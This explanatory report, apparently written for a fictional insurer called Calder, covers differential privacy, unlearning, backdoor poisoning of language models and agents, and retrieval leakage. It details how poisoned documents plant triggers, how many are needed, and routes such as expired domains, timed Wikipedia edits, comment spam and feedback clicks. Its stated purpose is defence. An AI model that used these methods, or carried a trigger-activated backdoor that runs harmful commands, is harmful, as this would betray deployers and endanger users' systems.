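The definition also limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of outside records, it can correctly flag at most e^ε times 1% of training records, plus δ. That is about 7.4% when ε is 2. When ε is 5, the formula gives 148%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The guarantee is very weak at that level, so any protection depends on how attacks perform in practice.

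The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step. The program calculates how each example would alter the weights and scales down any change above a fixed size (clipping). It then adds random noise to the combined change before applying it. Clipping alone is not reliable. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, it cut the extraction rate for LLaMA-3.2-1B from 64% to 2% at ten copies, but the rate at 50 copies was still 100%. When they also added noise, with an epsilon of 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across all four models.

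The loss of accuracy varied widely. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets about a third right, LLaMA-3.2-1B fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma-2-2B from 87% to 74%. Part of this loss may come from the batch size. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 examples, while *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) explains that DP-SGD depends on very large batches for good results. On the hospital data, the task score fell only from 0.719 to 0.701, though that score measures similarity to a reference text and may miss wrong details.

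Google applied differential privacy to pretraining in *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with one billion weights and an epsilon of at most 2. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. The model answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, against 40% for a comparable Gemma model, and overall it performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private fine-tuning takes less computation but does not remove anything the model memorised in pretraining.

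Calder would also need to decide what counts as one record. The guarantee normally covers a single training example, but a claimant with twenty letters in the set has twenty examples. To protect the claimant and not just each letter, Calder would have to limit the combined influence of all twenty.

### Why a trained model can't simply forget a record

Once a model has been trained on a claimant's letter, no one can find the letter's contribution and subtract it, the way they could delete a row from a database without changing the other rows. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, so the letter affects every later step.

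The reliable method is to take the model as it was before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without the letter. Calder could do this if it had kept the training set, perhaps handling several erasure requests in one run. Retraining would cost far more for a provider that had used the letter in pretraining.

Unlearning methods try to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. Szep and colleagues tested one that lowers the probability of selected names. They applied it to a fifth of the names in the discharge summaries, then tested the model on other names to see whether it would reveal fewer names in general. When the first letter was given, correct completions fell from about 46 to 29, but the number of distinct names hardly changed. These results are little evidence of whether the method can erase one particular person.

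It's also hard to prove that an erasure worked. Cooper and colleagues point out that a failed extraction is not evidence that the model hasn't memorised the text, because another prompt might still retrieve it. A filter that blocks the claimant's name in answers has the same weakness because it doesn't change the weights.

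## How poisoned training documents change a model

A model can memorise a claimant's phone number that is repeated in its training data, and an attacker can use the same effect to plant a backdoor. If enough training examples pair a trigger with a particular behaviour, the model learns to produce that behaviour whenever the trigger appears.

### How a model learns a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. Someone fine-tunes a small open model to answer questions about capital cities. Many questions include a guess, such as "I think the answer is Quito", and the model learns to give the right answer whatever the user guesses. An attacker then alters a fraction of the training examples so that each question starts with "Quartz ledger:" and each answer agrees with the user's guess, right or wrong.

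Training treats these examples like any others. Always agreeing with the user would fit the altered examples but not the clean ones, and never agreeing would do the reverse. Because the phrase reliably separates the two groups, the model learns to agree after the phrase and answer correctly everywhere else. The clean examples help the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the phrase is absent.

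The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended result occurs. In this example, it is the share of questions containing the trigger on which the model repeats a wrong guess, and it is close to 100%. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary questions the model gets right, stays at about 88%, the same as before. An ordinary test measures only clean accuracy, and to find the backdoor by asking questions, a tester would have to guess the trigger phrase.

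*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why poisoning hardly changes clean accuracy. It analyses a very simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of the examples in one group and switches their labels. For small π, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π². If the attacker poisons 0.1% of that group, π² is one in a million.

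A backdoor trigger can work through parts of a model that already handle ordinary language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion weights with a backdoor, planted in pretraining, that switches the output to another language. Of the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) most involved in processing the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that normally encode the output language. Disabling those heads would probably damage the model's ordinary use of language too.

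### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. That would make large models hard to attack, because they are trained on more data. To control 0.1% of the data for a model trained on 260 billion model tokens, an attacker would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

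Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained every size on about 20 model tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training.

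Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

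The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Seeing more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the 13-billion-weight model.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 model tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion model tokens used to train the largest model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion normally used to train the smallest.

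The planted behaviour was only gibberish, however. At Calder, a backdoor of this kind would be a nuisance because the claims assistant would fail on letters containing the trigger, but it would not leak a file or approve a false invoice. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

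The researchers also tested a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German, by continuing to pretrain an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many appeared in the same training step. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

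### What the count means for a fine-tuning set

Calder does not control pretraining, but it chooses its fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training sets held between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the set. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those without it.

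A buyer would not have spotted the poisoning from that model's scores on ordinary tests. On 100 easy school science questions, the original Llama model got 95% right, a version fine-tuned without poison got 50% and the poisoned version got 75%. Fine-tuning had made both fine-tuned versions worse at multiple-choice questions, and a buyer comparing them would have preferred the one with the backdoor.

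The researchers then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older commercial model. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. In a formula they fitted to the results, the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the set's size, which, using natural logarithms, rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 as the set grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Training settings mattered more. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

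A more complicated behaviour can take many more poisoned examples to teach. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights to add a hidden, harmful action to its normal work when a trigger was present. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Chance also affected the results near the threshold. Four runs on the same mixture reached nearly the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

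The same runs show that the attacker relies on clean data to keep a backdoor hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that 2%, and the rest would have been easier to catch.

Suppose Calder fine-tunes a model on 100,000 closed claims, and an attacker has poisoned 90 of them, or 0.09%. Adding another 100,000 clean claims would halve that share but, on this evidence, give very little protection. Calder may also train on each claim several times, whereas Souly and colleagues went through their data once. The attacker might then need fewer poisoned claims, because each would affect the model more than once.

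A garage that wanted its name to trigger generous estimates could send Calder 90 invoices within months, but an adjuster would write the decisions that the model learns to imitate. In the experiments, the attacker wrote both the input and the answer. To succeed, the garage would need adjusters to have overpaid it many times, or help from someone who can change the decisions. Old files in which Calder paid the garage a normal amount would also weaken the link between its name and generous estimates. The contractor who assembled the training set could carry out the attack much more easily, since he can edit both the invoices and the decisions and pick a trigger that appears nowhere else.

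### A backdoor that survives later training

After pretraining, a commercial model goes through several more rounds of training before release, and these could erase a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through the whole process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion model tokens, of which poisoned documents made up 0.1%. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, a program that carries out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer. They did this with three rounds of clean training, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and tasks whose results a program can check.

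The planted behaviour was a harmful action on the user's computer. The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker must later place it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary string that comes up in the victim's own work, in this case any file path containing a particular company's name. This trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

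The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the agent took the harmful action at least once. They argue that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives the share of prompts counted as successes and the average success rate of a single attempt, both after all three rounds of clean training.

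| Weights | Ordinary string: at least once in 32 | Ordinary string: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-attempt figure better reflects the risk when one employee gives the agent one task. For the largest model, the chance of success is about even with the ordinary string and less than one in fifty with the rare one. The rare-string successes also came from a minority of prompts, with only 10.5% producing at least one success in 32 attempts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% would have done so.

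Part of the gap between the triggers may come from the test prompts. The ordinary-string prompts were requests to set something up on a computer, which resembles the planted action. The researchers removed similar tasks from the rare-string prompts. Clean models never took the harmful action on either set, so the poison caused it. But the researchers report no test of poisoned models on the same setup requests with a neutral file path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name and how much on the type of request.

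On the trigger-free prompts tested, the trained agents took the harmful action in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so these scores showed no sign of a problem either.

The 92.7% result came from poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and action in ordinary prose. Sample conversations that demonstrated the action reached only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that the model learns the prose statement as something like a fact, which later training does not correct, while a demonstrated reply is easier to overwrite.

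The poisoning was more successful in larger models in every version of the experiment, but the largest model had only 4 billion weights, and commercial models can be far larger. The trend may not hold for other kinds of poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison meant to shift a model's preferences. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, but under 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

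### Is a fixed number of documents enough?

Souly and colleagues describe their poison as a number of documents and Hu and colleagues mostly as a percentage, so the two results are easier to compare in model tokens. In Hu's corpus, 0.1% is 100 million model tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed. The lowest amount in Hu's main series, 0.0005%, is 500,000 model tokens, which is close to Souly's figure.

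| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned model tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly, 13 billion weights, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Success |
| Hu, 4 billion weights, ordinary string | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| Hu, 4 billion weights, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% (single attempt 0.07%) |
| Hu, 4 billion weights, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% (single attempt 0.04%) |
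| Hu, 4 billion weights, rare string | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% (single attempt 4.0%) |

Each of Hu's rows describes a single training run. For the percentages outside the brackets, at least one success in 32 attempts counts as a success. The last row shows 20.0% where the earlier table shows 10.5% because the earlier figure is an average of three runs.

So 250 documents are not always enough. They were enough to produce gibberish, but in all five of Hu's runs with 250 documents the attack success rate was 0.0%. Hu's documents were much shorter, though, at about 200 model tokens each, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much poisoned text as Souly's. The run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison because it used slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues did. In that run, the harmful action appeared in about one attempt in 1,400.

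This is consistent with Souly's main finding that the number of examples needed *for a given behaviour* hardly changes as the clean data grows. The number varies widely between behaviours. Fewer than 100 examples made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German, while the hidden action that Pallakonda and colleagues planted took 750 or more. Hu's action also had to survive three further rounds of training.

To test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to teach a model an action like the one Hu and colleagues studied, researchers would have to hold that number constant, increase the clean data and repeat each run several times. Hu and colleagues came closest to this when they put 50,000 rare-string documents in each of three corpora. The attack success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, trained on 15 billion model tokens, 20.8% for the middle one, trained on 40 billion, and 0.8% for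 the largest, trained on 100 billion. That pattern is not what we would expect if success depended only on the number of poisoned documents or only on their percentage. It may be mostly chance, because each model was trained only once, and attack success ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three otherwise identical runs at the 0.1% poisoning rate.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) models how much worse a system gets at predicting clean text when a share ε of its training data is bad. In this simplified model, the damage is proportional to a power of ε. The power depends on q, a parameter for how often extreme values occur in the data, and on how the number of training examples compares with the number of features the system must learn. If the two numbers are comparable, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). If examples are far more plentiful than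 features, it grows as ε^(2−2/q). With q = 2, the powers are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the share of poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

This theory concerns a model's overall quality. It can help explain why a poisoned model's ordinary scores look normal, because in both regimes the damage shrinks towards zero along with the share of poison. It cannot be used to determine how many documents an attacker needs. Halder and colleagues state that they do not measure whether a backdoor works, and they leave the behaviour of real language models at very small poison rates to future experiments.

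The theory by Seddik and Seddik comes closer because it models attack success. It calculates how strong a trigger must be to work when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one group. If the classifier can only reweight fixed features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can learn new features, as modern networks do, the strength grows as π^(−1/4). When the poisoned fraction falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the trigger must therefore be about 3 times as strong with learned features, compared with 10 times with fixed ones. This helps explain why backdoors remain easy to plant as clean data grows. But the fraction still matters in this model, and a trigger in a text has no obvious "strength" to increase, so the theory supports a slow rise in difficulty rather than a strictly fixed number of poisoned documents.

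The evidence suggests that the percentage of poisoned training data is a poor measure of safety. A company can't assume that a large training set dilutes an attack, or that every backdoor would take 250 documents. In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, but a real attacker would first have to get them in.

### Poison in more than one training round

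Different people often supply the data for each round of training after pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on more than one of these rounds. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, some of which they had poisoned so that the model would comply when a trigger phrase appeared. When they poisoned 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, in line with Souly's counts. A round of preference training on clean data then reduced the success rate to almost zero.

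For the smallest model, the attack worked much better when the preference data contained poison. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of 100%. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, while poisoning 4% of the refusals alone gave 0%. Sanderson and colleagues treat the first two attacks as having the same total budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. The split between the datasets also mattered, since poisoning 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the preference pairs gave only 60.8%.

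The researchers also tried a method in which a separate model learns to score answers, and its scores then guide the training. On the larger models, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the scoring data had little effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor. A company that tested each dataset separately would have judged both attacks harmless.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. This fits poorly with one of their experiments, in which they put a clean round of preference training between two poisoned rounds and the second poisoned round failed to restore the backdoor. Their results are good evidence that poison in consecutive rounds adds up, but weaker evidence that a backdoor remains dormant after a clean round.

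Hu's backdoor, by contrast, was almost unchanged by clean preference training, going from 92.0% to 91.3%. The difference probably comes from the kind of behaviour planted. Preference training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which opposes the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted, but it contains little or nothing about the computer commands in Hu's experiment. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success of the German switch to below 30%. They also cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which gibberish backdoors survived later training while backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not.

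A provider's safety training is therefore unlikely to remove a backdoor that makes a model overpay one garage, because that training does not cover repair estimates. If the poison is in Calder's own claims files, it reaches the model only after the provider's safety training, and no further safety training follows unless Calder adds it.

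## How poisoned text gets into training data and what removes it

To poison pretraining data, an outside attacker must place text on a page that a web crawler visits, and the software that cleans the crawled data must fail to remove it. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, repeats the popular figure of fewer than 300 poisoned files, but that figure includes only files that reach the training set.

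### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to get poisoned text into training data. Both exploit the delay between when someone checks a page and when someone else trains on it.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain's registration expires, whoever buys it controls what its old addresses return. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set. The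 model they trained on it mislabelled the targeted image in 60% of cases.

The second attack works on text. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, so developers train on the snapshots it publishes. At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied the English edition twice a month, taking the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when Wikipedia would copy an article, usually to within about 30 minutes, so an attacker could make a false edit just before then. The snapshot keeps that edit even if an editor removes it a minute later, and about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the snapshot, so poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's edit limits and bans to hold back a large-scale attack.

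### The route through public comments

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set that comes mostly from the general web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf et al.) therefore studies the comment sections under articles and blog posts. Its method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment someone tries to post on a random page ends up in the training set.

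| Step | Share that passes | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | 0.13% |

The last step combines three filters. Simple rules, such as those on length and repetition, keep 28.8% of pages. An English-language check keeps 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier keeps 47.1% of what remains.

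To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would need to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013 pages, or roughly 190,000. Only about 6,500 of those would have a comment section, and a program can skip the rest. Someone who already runs comment-spamming software could manage this.

The real number is probably higher. Graf and colleagues separately examined about 373,000 pages with comment sections and found that only 23% had a form that needed no account. An attacker without accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages. The researchers also replaced existing comments with poisoned ones on saved copies of pages, so spam filters and moderators could not block or remove them.

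The target of 250 may also be too low, because Souly and colleagues used much longer documents. The comments averaged about 38 words, or perhaps 50 model tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as the study used. Matching that amount would take more than 8,000 surviving comments and about six million attempts.

The wording of a comment hardly affects whether it survives filtering, because the filters evaluate whole pages. They don't detect the poison, and pages with poisoned comments survived 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. An attacker can also do little to raise the odds. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, and survival did not improve significantly.

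Attackers cannot poison training data by buying advertisements on thousands of sites, because the advertiser's text never reaches it. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, saves a page before its scripts run, when advertising slots are usually empty. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million slots. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page whose contents the crawler could not read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it stray code or topic links generated by Google.

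Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on four kinds of poison. Random characters meant to make a model write gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that teaches a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. Where the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70% but the trigger in only 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65%. Rewriting therefore removes most poison that depends on an exact string but lets through most false claims in fluent prose.

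### Why two studies disagree about later training

Later training removes more of Graf's poison from larger models, while Hu's backdoor survives better as models grow. The table compares the two experiments at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, using the more successful of Hu's poisons.

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Preferring one company to a rival, such as Boeing to Airbus | Running a harmful command |
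| Trigger | None | A company's name in a file path |
| Poisoned text | 40 short questions with answers, used repeatedly | About 500,000 different documents |
| Measure | How often the model gives the favoured answer a higher probability | Share of prompts with the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts |
| Smallest model after later training | 7.4 points above a clean model (65 million weights) | 13.1% (0.6 billion weights) |
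| Largest model after later training | 2.6 points above a clean model (1.3 billion weights) | 92.7% (4 billion weights) |

The generous measure that Hu and colleagues used does not explain the disagreement, because their success rate for a single attempt also rises steeply with model size. The amount of poison does not explain it either. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training text, so those models saw more poison in total, yet they still lost more of its effect. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

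The planted behaviour is a more likely cause. A preference for Boeing affects every question on the subject and has to compete with everything else in the training data about Boeing and Airbus. A command tied to a trigger has no such competition, because ordinary training text almost never contains the two together. The variety of the poison may also matter. Hu and colleagues spread the same association over many topics and styles, which could help a model apply it in new settings, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated 40 examples thousands of times.

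Survival also means something different in the two papers. Graf's models all showed a shift of about 19 to 21 points before the later training, so Graf could measure how much of it each model kept. Hu's models seldom took the harmful action until fine-tuning had taught them to work as agents, so part of the rise with model size could be due to larger models becoming better agents. An experiment that planted both behaviours in the same models would show how much each difference matters.

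Until then, size can't be used to judge safety. A false claim that a particular garage is reliable resembles Graf's poison, so it may fade, but a hidden command is more like Hu's and may persist.

### Who can write to a company's own training data

An attacker doesn't need a web crawler to get poisoned text into Calder's fine-tuning data, because the company already collects text from many people. How much control these writers have varies by source.

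| Training data | Who can write to it | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets and claims letters | Any customer, garage or stranger | The request, but not the reply |
| Internal wiki | Employees and contractors with a login | Whole pages |
| Feedback ratings | Anyone who uses the assistant | The question, and which answers count as good |
| Examples labelled by a contractor | The contractor's staff | The request and the correct answer |
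| Downloaded datasets and models | Their makers, and anyone who supplied or altered them | Potentially everything |

Feedback ratings are easy to overlook because a thumbs-up button doesn't look like a way to edit training data. For the smallest model that Sanderson and colleagues tested, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs was enough, which would be 30 clicks if Calder trained on 2,000 ratings. A dishonest adjuster could put a trigger in his own questions, but he would have to wait for the assistant to write an answer worth rewarding. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises companies to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data.

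A company that downloads a model also takes on any poison in it. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed about an hour and less than $100 to poison an open model, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Model files can also carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads them. File formats that store only the weights stop that malware, but they don't remove a backdoor, because it is part of the weights.

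### Cases outside research

Confirmed attacks outside research are hard to find. Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs that someone had already used their expired-domain trick. One domain had a new owner and was serving different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements.

Agencies from eight countries, including Australia, the UK and the US, make a stronger claim in their current joint guidance, updated in March 2026. The edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, and cites earlier joint reporting on AI data security. The NSA's 2025 guidance describes such attacks in general terms but names no victim. The NCSC-NZ edition mentions research in which several organisations had been victims, but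 doesn't name them either. It is more specific about malware, and reports that malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms in 2025 and that security checks missed them.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed false information to AI systems. Misinformation groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries can draw on pages retrieved during the search, so the false claim may not have come from training data.

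The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because few companies have a way to look for a backdoor.

### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a log that allows additions but no silent edits, with a digital signature from whoever makes each change. It also recommends using hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A company that finds a file no longer matches its recorded hash before a training run should stop and investigate.

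Hashes block the expired-domain attack completely, and six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now publish them. But checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The rest of those still online had changed, perhaps often because a website had resized or recompressed them. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested delaying each snapshot by a day to include editors' corrections. They estimated that this would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

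NCSC-NZ points out that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before the data was published. A contractor at Calder could write a poisoned example and sign it, and the example would pass both checks. If the poisoning is discovered later, Calder can use the signing record to find every other example he supplied.

Filters are meant to recognise the poison itself. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) trained a classifier to tell clean examples from four kinds of poison, using 12,000 examples of each. It classified 40% of test examples correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Used as a filter, it let through between 4,266 and 11,965 poisoned examples of each kind. A real defender would do worse, because a company wouldn't have thousands of labelled samples of the poison it is looking for.

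Even a good filter may not be enough when a small number of examples can plant a backdoor. If the filter catches 95% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to submit 5,000. Closing off a whole route into the training data can work better. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from web pages before training, which loses some useful discussion but works without having to recognise poisoned text.

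The NSA recommends adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. This advice looks outdated, because results that Souly and colleagues published a few months later contradict it. Both sets of guidance also recommend training several models on different parts of the data and comparing their answers. This could expose a contractor whose examples all went into one part, but would fail if they were in every part. Neither document gives a measured success rate for the method.

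### Clean retraining and backdoor detection

If Calder discovers that a contractor poisoned its claims data, it can retrain the model without his examples, just as it would to erase a claimant's letter. This removes the poison as long as the provenance record identifies all of it. Retraining doesn't help if the poison was in the provider's pretraining data.

Training the poisoned model further on clean data is cheaper but less reliable, as Hu's backdoor shows. More specialised methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal even when the defender did not know the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal signals to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist it.

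The same paper describes a Microsoft scanner that makes use of the model's memorisation of poisoned training examples. It gets the model to reproduce parts of those examples, looks for recurring strings and tests which of them behave like triggers. For backdoors with a fixed output, it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a strong result, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in five. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models.

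The scanner mainly looks for fixed strings. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) built backdoors that respond to the language the user writes in, which no single string would reveal. The scanner also examines the model's internal workings, so Calder could run it on an open model but would have to rely on the provider to scan a rented one.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for a trigger's topic rather than its exact wording. One test model repeated a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a tester would know what to investigate but would not yet have proof.

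Other detectors monitor the model while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal signals as input. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper cites probes that recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, so the figure may not hold for backdoors that an attacker designed to avoid detection.

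Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's actions before they take effect is more practical, because a backdoored agent has to issue the harmful command whatever its trigger is. Calder could require a second person to approve any repair estimate far above the usual price. That would catch a large overpayment whether it came from a backdoor, a forged invoice or an honest mistake. It would miss a garage that gets an extra 5% on every job.

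## Who can see what through a retrieval system

A retrieval system is designed to fetch company text and show it to the person asking, whereas a fine-tuned model repeats its training data only occasionally, as a side effect. Calder's claims assistant can therefore leak a fraud investigation while working as designed, without any planted document or hidden instruction.

### From document to answer

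Whoever sets up Calder's indexing program has to choose the chunk size. Mu and colleagues explain that large chunks obscure the central point and small ones break up the meaning. A separate embedding model computes the chunks' embeddings, and the program stores them in a vector database, which is built to find similar embeddings quickly. The program usually adds labels, such as the department that owns the document, and often the chunk's text.

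The usual measure of how close a question's embedding q is to a chunk's embedding d is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

Here |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, and a result near 0 means they are mostly unrelated.

Real embeddings often contain more than a thousand numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the adjuster asks, "Why haven't we paid Hill Garage?" and the embedding of her question is (2, 2, 1), which has a length of 3.

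| Chunk in Calder's index | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigator's message about Hill Garage | (2, 1, 2) | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Guideline on paying garages | (0, 4, 3) | 11 / (3 × 5) = 0.73 |
| Staff holiday rules | (1, −2, 2) | 0 / (3 × 3) = 0 |

If the system takes the best two chunks, it puts the investigator's message and the guideline into the prompt with the question. The model then answers that Calder suspects the garage of inflating its invoices. The adjuster may be the colleague the investigator suspects of helping.

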